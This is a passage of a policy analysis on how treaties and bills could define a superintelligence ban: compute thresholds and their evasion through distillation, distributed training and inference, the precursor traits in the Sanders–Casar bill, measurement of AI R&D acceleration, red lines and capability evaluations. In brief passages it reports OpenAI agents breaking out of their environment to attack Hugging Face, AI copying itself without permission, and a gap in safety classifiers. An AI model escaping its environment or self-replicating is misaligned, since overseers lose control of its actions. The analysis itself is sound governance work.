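The limit on chips is meant to slow secret training. One H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 can do about 1.6 × 10^16. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second and would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these chips.

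| Limit | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

In their notes on the chip limit, Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the first line, 10^22, on undeclared chips, but they consider the last, 10^24, impractical because it would take two years. The middle line is a weak point because someone with a legal, undeclared cluster and a downloaded model could break the post-training ban in a few months. Developers use post-training to teach a model to write software and work as an agent.

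### Other lines and what they trigger

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI proposed a similar treaty earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety regulations. It would also ban AGI and superintelligence by description, although the compute threshold is supposed to make such descriptions unnecessary.

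Miotti's cap is stricter than MIRI's because it forbids possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as building them. It would have made GPT-4, then a few months old, illegal to run. But the cap is also looser because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training at 16 or 8 bits, so a company could argue that hardly any of its computation counted.

Existing laws impose much lighter duties at their computing thresholds. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission treats the use of more than 10^23 FLOP in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10^25, the developer must carry out safety evaluations. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. A U.S. executive order, in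 force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

| Line | Text | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti, 2023 | Safety regulation |
| 10^22 | MIRI | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI | Ban on post-training |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Documentation and a copyright policy |
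| 10^24 | MIRI; Miotti, 2023 | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Safety evaluations |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports |

The EU and California can tolerate a poorly placed threshold because a company wrongly covered by it only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. A treaty that bans training has to set its threshold more carefully, and its supporters disagree about where. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Only four give numbers, and their outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre and Miotti each propose the highest figure, though Miotti's earlier cap was a thousand times lower. Governments can negotiate a number more easily than the meaning of "superintelligence" because they can choose one between their positions, but that compromise might not be safe.

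### How better methods wear down a limit

A FLOP limit stays fixed while developers keep getting more ability from each FLOP. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the requirement falls roughly ninefold in two years, so performance that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24.

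Newer estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a factor of 3.22 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. That figure comes from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of better hardware, so it measures efficiency in running models, not in training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess for training, including post-training, of about 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

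The highest estimate is in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each level of ability on a set of common tests, Scher measured how quickly the least computation any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a year, depending on how he combined the levels. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year.

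Some readers of the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, criticized the method. One pointed out that the results for individual levels ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, and that newer models may do well partly because their developers train them for the tests. Scher reran the analysis without two models that this critic thought had distorted it and got factors of 44 and 16. The critic still considered the method unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low, and gave a forecast for the next year that implied a factor of about 13.

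| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a world with MIRI's treaty | 5.7 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 20 | Scher's expectation | 9 months |
| 60 | Scher's highest result | 7 months |

The higher estimates are the relevant ones for a treaty. Scher measured how soon other developers can use less computing power to reproduce an ability that has already been demonstrated, which is what a violator would be doing. Most of the lower estimates bear more on how quickly the leading companies improve their methods.

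California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its recent models had mostly used no more than that, and "in many cases" considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that this included post-training and called it bad news for treaties that rely on counting computation. A reply noted that "mostly" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The largest training runs anywhere have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the threshold, which lawmakers chose in 2025 to identify frontier models, now seems to miss some of them. MIRI's ban would not have this problem yet, because its limit is 10^24 FLOP and would still cover a model that used a tenth of California's threshold.

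Miotti's treaty would have governments meet every year to lower the thresholds, which it calls "imperfect proxies", and MIRI's would let its technical body propose new ones. But lowering the thresholds works only while inspectors can find the chips. If efficiency triples each year, work that takes 16 H100s today will take 5 after one year, a single H100 after three, and a fifth of one after four, which is about the power of a good home computer. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

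The erosion might be slower under a treaty, for two reasons. First, MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is why Rahman assumes a yearly gain of only 1.5. Second, the gains may depend partly on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past improvement to two changes, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped large runs much more than small ones. If that is typical, a cap on the size of runs would also slow some of the progress. However, the experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about large runs extrapolate about 100,000-fold from them. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better data, which companies could keep improving under a limit on FLOP.

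### Computation spent when people use a model

A model can often give a better answer if it works for longer, by reasoning through more steps or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. This is called inference, and training limits don't cover it because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes any duty on inference. In its example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that can make many attempts. A training run of exactly 10^24 FLOP would be legal under MIRI's draft.

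A developer who uses less computation in training needs more for every answer to get the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts the computation needed for each answer about tenfold. By that estimate, a developer who cuts training a hundredfold would need 10 to 100 times as much computation for each answer. That rules out a cheap chatbot for millions of people, but it may not deter a government that wants a few very good answers about weapons design.

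*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring a system by a weighted sum of the logarithms of the computation used to train it and to run it. With both weights set to 1, 10^24 FLOP of training and 10^24 of use would score 48, the same as 10^26 and 10^22. This describes a system more fairly, but an inspector can't apply it in advance, because developers can estimate the total for training, while use continues for as long as anyone runs the model.

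The same gap leaves large teams of agents legal. Running ten thousand copies of a legal model adds nothing to its training computation, even if the copies can do much more together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty focuses on training. They argue that governments should prevent anyone from training a model that would be dangerous to run, because controlling use would require much more intrusive inspection. Inspectors under their treaty would see a team that ran on declared chips, but the treaty doesn't limit the team's size.

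### Learning from another model

Distilling a small model from a large one gets around the limit with less computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. If that ratio held for a modern model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the distilled model would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow such a run under inspection, and developers could distill from any of the large models that remain legal to use.

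Running the teacher to produce the training text can also take a great deal of computation. The notes at the start of the EU's AI Act count this computation toward a model's total. MIRI's definition of a training run excludes it, because producing text changes no parameters. Inspectors could also intervene, because they would see the training data before approving a run above 10^22 and could recognize a model's output in it. The draft also limits monitored runs to a list of approved techniques, and the technical body could leave distillation off that list. Either way, the parties would rely on the inspectors' judgment, which the numerical limits were meant to make less necessary.

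Ordinary modification takes even less computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, 1% would be 3.8 × 10^23 operations, which is over MIRI's limit for post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, it would be 3.3 × 10^22, which would be legal with approval.

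### Training in many places at once

A developer could also divide a forbidden training run among many small sites. Chips in a data center exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then send the other sites a compressed summary of what changed. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled whether a developer could use these methods to evade MIRI's draft with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, home-quality internet and about two years to finish.

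| Training FLOP | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The first row is the most worrying for MIRI, because a small company could afford $1.6 million. It is also the best supported, because Rahman extrapolates only about twofold from the largest real run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model called Covenant-72B. The last row requires extrapolating about 200-fold. Training in this way is inefficient, and Rahman estimates that the run in the last row would produce a model no better than an ordinary data center could with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

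Two secretly linked sites would break MIRI's draft treaty from the first day, because it counts chips as one cluster if people have networked them to work together. But the sites would be hard to find, and better wording wouldn't solve that. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since each site would need less bandwidth than an average American home has. He recommends tracking individual chips and rewarding whistleblowers. He also recommends requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, as well as fast ones, because every site has to store a large part of the model.

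### A filter or a ban

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these limits in 2024. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The evidence since then mostly supports her first point, that the relationship is uncertain and changing. Estimates of efficiency now vary more widely, and companies get much more out of a model after its first training run than they did then.

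Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, but thought it was the best available first filter because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, and outsiders can check it. They advised examining models above the threshold more closely and basing the developer's obligations on the results rather than on computation alone.

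Hooker and her opponents disagree less than it seems, since neither side thinks a computing threshold can separate dangerous models from safe ones. MIRI's draft has two main thresholds. The one at 10^22 is a filter of the kind Heim and Koessler had in mind, because inspectors review each run above it and decide whether to allow it. Above 10^24, the draft bans runs based on computation alone, with some exceptions. To defend that ban, MIRI must also argue that no examination could be trusted to find the danger in time.

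Some company scientists have proposed setting limits by a language model's "loss" instead, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the trend in loss for his company.

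Basing the limit on loss would solve part of the efficiency problem. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP, the loss stays the same. Developers can also forecast loss before a training run. But Jared Kaplan cautioned that this approach has drawbacks. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the later stage, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A foreign inspector would also have to test the model to check its loss, but could calculate an upper limit on FLOP from the number of chips in a building, without relying on the company's reports.

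### The price of a low limit

The limit in MIRI's ban is lower than the computing power it took to train many models already in use. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the limit, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times. Their owners could go on running them, so users would notice no change at first. But a company could not train a replacement of the same size with up-to-date knowledge, and any training to improve the old model would have to stay under 10^23 FLOP. A hospital or a translation service would be stuck with aging software, even though its own system had never posed the danger that the ban is meant to prevent.

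Even much milder rules attract this complaint. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed American safety rule that would begin at 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about a hundredth of what leading models use and the expense would fall hardest on small developers. A ban at a tenth of that level would affect far more small developers, though it would also stop their larger rivals.

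Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A limit that is too low would deprive people of some useful software for a time, but they believe one that is too high could lead to everyone's death, and nobody knows what scale of training would be enough to cause that. They therefore set the limit below the level at which they expected the methods of mid-2025 to become dangerous, leaving some room for those methods to improve. They also point out that earlier treaties set limits below what countries already had, as when the naval powers scrapped battleships after 1922. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will find this argument unpersuasive, and the choice of limit can't settle how likely the danger is.

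The room for improvement is already shrinking. The drafters made their comparison with the best models of August 2025. By December 2026, sixteen months later, each FLOP would be about four times as effective if efficiency rose threefold a year, and about 22 times as effective if it rose tenfold. To keep the original margin, negotiators signing the treaty now would have to lower the ban from 10^24 FLOP to between 2.3 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^22. Either limit would also outlaw new training of the 8-billion-parameter model. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could exceed the lower limit in about twelve weeks, so negotiators would have to reduce the limit on chips too.

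## Defining the ban by precursor capabilities

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on abilities doesn't have to be tightened whenever developers find a more efficient method. A treaty that forbids AI that can do AI research by itself would cover such a system whether its developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^22. Hernández and Schuett both recommended this kind of approach. Negotiators would forbid the abilities that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, known as precursor capabilities, and would rely less on defining superintelligence itself.

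The Chemical Weapons Convention treats ingredients similarly. Thiodiglycol, a liquid used in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard gas, so factories that make more than a ton a year have to declare it. Chemists know that step, but nobody knows the steps from a current model to superintelligence, so any list of AI precursors is partly guesswork.

### The list in the American bill

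The Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493, lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Between them, Reason and Roll Call describe five. Each draws on abilities that also have harmless uses:

| Trait | Ordinary work that needs a similar ability |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Writing and testing software |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Finding a hospital's security flaws before criminals do |
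| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Developing vaccines |
| Deceiving humans | Playing a fraudster in a training exercise for bank staff |
| Modifying its own functions | Installing a new tool or rewriting saved instructions |

Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and deployment inside a company counts. "Possess" could cover a student who has downloaded a published model. The penalties also apply to people who act recklessly, which usually means that they knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A court could dissolve a company that broke the law. The maximum sentence is 20 years, which the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

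The one-trait rule covers a system that is superhuman only at designing better AI, which definitions based on general ability miss. It also covers a small model distilled from a large one, however little computation its training took. But the ban becomes as broad as its most loosely defined trait. For example, a phone keyboard that learns its owner's spelling arguably modifies its own functions, so the ban could cover it.

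### What "could lead to" adds

According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, then lists the six. Lawyers could treat the six as examples or as a complete list.

If the listed capabilities are only examples, prosecutors could add others, such as better memory or skill at arithmetic, because these could also lead to superintelligence. The definition also sets no minimum probability that a capability will lead to superintelligence and no limit on how many further steps that could take. It is therefore open to the objection to vague risk standards that the Supreme Court upheld in *Johnson*.

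If the list is complete, the phrase is less harmful and might help. The maker of the phone keyboard could argue that its kind of self-modification could never lead to superintelligence. Exempting the keyboard would be sensible, but the court would have to decide what leads to superintelligence, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. Drafters could avoid this by stating that only the listed traits count and defining each one narrowly enough to exclude the keyboard.

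### Does the bill ban current models?

In their September press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. The magazine Reason concluded that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing.

In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the software blogger Ganglani (2026) wrote that no AI on the market meets the bill's definition. Both he and Reason could be right, because he was discussing the definition of superintelligence and Reason was discussing the precursors. A company could break this law for years without anyone coming close to superintelligence.

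The sponsors could reply that the purpose is to stop current development. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, quotes Sanders comparing the situation to racing towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes". In its press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

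This is a fair answer to the complaint that the bill covers too much, since a law meant to stop current development has to cover current models. But it doesn't address the complaint about clarity. The bill is not meant to pause all AI, so developers need to know which systems they may still build, and a useful office agent probably has at least one of the traits in a mild form.

The bill already has a clearer way to stop current development. According to Stan, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new department had staff and rules, and companies could then seek approval to continue. But the ban on precursor traits appears to have no such endpoint. If today's models already have forbidden traits, a company seeking approval to build their successors would not know what it could lawfully propose.

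### Recursive self-improvement as a legal term

In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Reason found that S. 5493 uses the term only once and does not define it.

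A definition would have to identify the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what might happen once AI can do all of that research. Developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Progress could then speed up, or it could fade as researchers use up the easy improvements and the remaining ones become harder to find.

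A simple model expresses this contest as a number, r, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the automated workforce:

- If r is 2, each doubling in efficiency takes about 30% less time than the one before. Progress keeps accelerating.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

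A law could forbid only the accelerating kind. That would target what supporters fear most, but nobody could confirm that r was above 1 without watching several rounds of improvement. Even then, experts could disagree about how much of the improvement came from software rather than extra chips.

A law could instead forbid any use of AI to improve AI. This ban would apply from the start, but it would also cover methods engineers have used for years. Ganglani's example is automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many settings for a training run and keeps the best. He describes self-improvement as a matter of degree, with such searches at the weak end and coding agents that write and run their own tests further along.

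Ganglani describes recursive self-improvement as a system improving its design "without human intervention". If Congress used that wording, a company could avoid the ban by having an employee approve each new design with a click. A better test would be whether people contribute anything the AI could not do itself.

### How much research has AI automated?

The bill's first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Two assessments from November 2026 show that this wording would be hard to apply.

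OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

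These agents plainly qualify if automating "the process" means automating any part of it, but not if it means automating the whole process. In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI explained that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. A prosecutor would favor the broader meaning, and OpenAI's lawyers would favor the narrower one. Reason pointed out that "greatly" doesn't settle which meaning is right, because it applies only to "accelerate".

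Nor does a success rate of 46% mean that research goes 46% faster. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, or 300 hours in all. They give every task to an agent, spend half an hour checking each result and redo the failures themselves:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completes | 23 | 46 |
| Hours spent checking | 50 | 50 |
| Hours spent redoing failures | 231 | 162 |
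| Total hours | 281 | 212 |
| Speed compared with no agent | 1.07 times | 1.42 times |

If such tasks make up half of the researchers' working time, the overall gain in October is only about 17%. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar point about programming. If coding takes half of a team's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double the team's useful output.

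To assess the speed of progress directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

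The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

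METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. He also observed that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

Doubling the speed of progress would ordinarily count as a great acceleration. But a company facing dissolution would point to the lower estimates, and the bill sets no figure for a court to compare them with.

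### Putting a number in place of "greatly"

Negotiators could supply one. A treaty clause might read:

> An AI system greatly accelerates AI research if using it makes a developer's scores on the agreed index rise at least 1.5 times as fast as they would without it.

To apply this, inspectors would need to separate the effect of AI from everything else that speeds up research, such as extra staff. In the following table, AI accounts for 80% of the increase in every row, although METR offered that share only as a rough guess about the current acceleration. For the main estimate, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, which gives 1.72 times the earlier rate. For simplicity, the calculation uses the earlier rate as the baseline and ignores the other 20% of the increase.

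| Analysis | Total rate compared with earlier | Rate with AI's share only | Limit of 1.5 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | Legal | Legal |
| All developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | Legal | Legal |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | Illegal | Legal |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | Illegal | Illegal |

The number makes the disagreement clearer but does not resolve it. The treaty would also have to specify the index, the period and the method of analysis. Even then, inspectors would depend on the company for most of the data. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. American companies would be even less willing to share such information with Chinese inspectors.

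A company's own threshold can be hard to apply too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not say anything firmer, even after seeing a private version of the company's report and a great deal of unpublished data.

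A numerical limit on acceleration would also miss some important cases. It would apply to the progress of a whole company, which may use several models at once, so inspectors couldn't tell from the rate which "system" had broken the law. The bill's first trait is a capacity, but the rate measures what a company does with its AI. A laboratory could therefore own an excellent automated researcher and stay legal by leaving it idle until a rival caught up. Inspectors would also need months of scores before they could calculate a rate, and Mowshowitz thought that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

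The choice of baseline also matters. If the treaty compared each year's pace with the previous year's, a company could speed up by 1.4 times every year without reaching the limit of 1.5, and after four years it would be moving almost four times as fast as when it started. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it requires an index that still works years later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

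### Requiring a combination of traits

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's president, Aguirre, proposed looking for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which concern him most. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a program that predicts protein shapes is very good at one task but doesn't act on its own. Aguirre would put the strictest safety rules on systems with all three properties and lighter rules on those with one or two. He would impose the outright ban through a cap on computing power.

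A ban on systems that have all of several traits is much narrower than a ban on systems that have any one of them. If each trait appeared in 20% of AI systems, independently of the others, a ban on systems with any of six traits would cover 74% of systems, while a ban on systems with all of three traits would cover 0.8%. The actual difference would be smaller because more capable models usually have more of the traits, so the traits tend to occur together.

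Aguirre's combination protects narrow scientific tools better than the American list does, but it would not cover a narrow system that was superhuman at designing AI. Negotiators would also have to define "highly" for each of the three properties. Autonomy is especially hard to define because it depends partly on how the customer uses the model. The same model waits for instructions in a chat window but runs for days when someone connects it to a company's email and bank account.

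*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, proposes separate prohibitions. For about twenty years, nobody would be allowed to build AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, or AI that reaches a superhuman level at general tasks. The plan would also forbid "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers can't justify in advance their claims about what the system will be unable to do.

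The rule on breaking out is the easiest to illustrate, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had done that. The rule on unbounded AI is the most demanding. Like the proposal to treat every system as AGI unless it is "verifiably incapable", it requires developers to prove that a system's capabilities are limited. Few general-purpose models would pass, because developers often learn what these models can do only after training them.

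### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The call left the exact list to governments, but its organizers gave examples of uses, such as putting AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons, and of behaviors, such as an AI copying itself without permission.

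Red lines and precursor lists overlap but have different purposes. A precursor matters because of what it might lead to, whereas crossing a red line is unacceptable in itself. Governments can therefore agree on a red line while disagreeing about superintelligence, which makes red lines easier to negotiate. But a superintelligence could cross none of the red lines, so a treaty made only of red lines would not ban superintelligence.

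### Restricting research methods

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty restricts research instead of systems. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better model designs and training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on more powerful AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which must stop.

This would slow the erosion of the limits on computing power. Article VIII also applies before anyone has built a system, so it covers preparations that a test of a finished model would miss.

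Research on training methods is harder to detect than a data center, because a new method may begin as a page of algebra. Large experiments need chips that the treaty would already monitor, but someone can test a small improvement on a legal cluster. Research done for other purposes can also advance AI. A mathematician who finds a faster way to fit a weather model may have improved AI training without meaning to.

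Biology has a precedent. In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. This wording was much more exact than "could lead to", because it named the viruses and the dangerous change. Even so, officials later allowed 10 of the 21 halted projects to resume. The pause was also simple to enforce because it only withheld public money, whereas private companies pay for most advanced AI research.

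### Capability, use or line of research

Many of the disagreements about precursor lists come from treating different kinds of ban as if they were the same. The example of hacking shows how they differ:

| What the treaty forbids | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | Owning a model that can break into secure computers | Defenders lose it as well |
| A use | Breaking into someone's computer with a model | The model remains available to thieves, and might act without an order |
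| A line of research | Developing methods that make models better at breaking in | It covers research that would also improve security |

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorized cyberattacks. But "unauthorized" describes a use rather than a capability, because the same attack is lawful when a bank hires someone to test its defenses. Most countries already punish unauthorized hacking, so banning that use would add little for human offenders. Banning the capability would do more, but a model that writes good software can usually find faults in software too, and removing one ability without damaging the other may be very difficult.

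Help with biological weapons is a better candidate for a capability ban, since relatively few people need that knowledge for their work, but the boundary is still hard to draw. The September press release cites the creation of new viruses with AI as evidence of danger. But in 2025, scientists in California used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria, partly in the hope of treating antibiotic-resistant infections.

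For AI research, a ban on the use looks more workable than the other two bans. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that researchers in many sciences are trying to speed up their work with AI. A treaty could leave that work alone and forbid developers to let AI work on the code, data or design of any model above a stated size, such as MIRI's approval line of 10^22 FLOP. Judges would not have to decide what "greatly" means, and a bank could use the same coding agent freely. Inspectors in a declared data center could check the agent's logs, but they would still need to find work that a company had moved elsewhere.

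Such a rule would forbid what OpenAI's researchers now do every day, and it would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher and could help protect critical infrastructure. Negotiators could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and better at research.

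## Capability evaluations as the legal trigger

A treaty that forbids particular abilities needs a way to find out which models have them. Companies already use capability evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do, and tie extra safeguards to the results. Negotiators could use such results to trigger a ban. People have to make several judgments to produce a test score, and a government could dispute any of them, even though a score sounds firmer than a phrase like "greatly accelerate".

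### From a feared harm to a score

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that could, so the test worked much like a legal trigger:

1. Anthropic named the harm. It feared that someone with an ordinary science degree could use the model to make and use such a weapon.
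2. It chose a task to stand for the harm. Volunteers could not safely make a weapon, so they wrote a plan for acquiring one.
3. It set a score. It estimated that the risk would be significant if the model made the plans at least five times as good, and acceptable at 2.8 times or less.
4. It decided how much elicitation to require, meaning the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Volunteers had up to two days and used a version without the usual safeguards.
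5. It ran the test. Volunteers with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much.
6. It attached a consequence. Anthropic released the model with tighter security and stronger filters against dangerous requests.

The result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the danger. A cautious company can do that, but under a treaty, a government whose company scored 2.5 would point out that the score was below the limit of 2.8.

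The groups were also small, and each average could be off by about 13 points. If the two errors ran in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the result was compatible with either an acceptable or a significant risk.

The protections also have to work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

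A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the previous report. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the third version of its policy dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility makes sense while researchers are still learning what to measure, but a treaty would give governments little assurance about their rivals if each could rewrite its own threshold.

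### Two laws that require testing

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives regulators a version of these steps to check. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it is a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. A signatory must assess at least four kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
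- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

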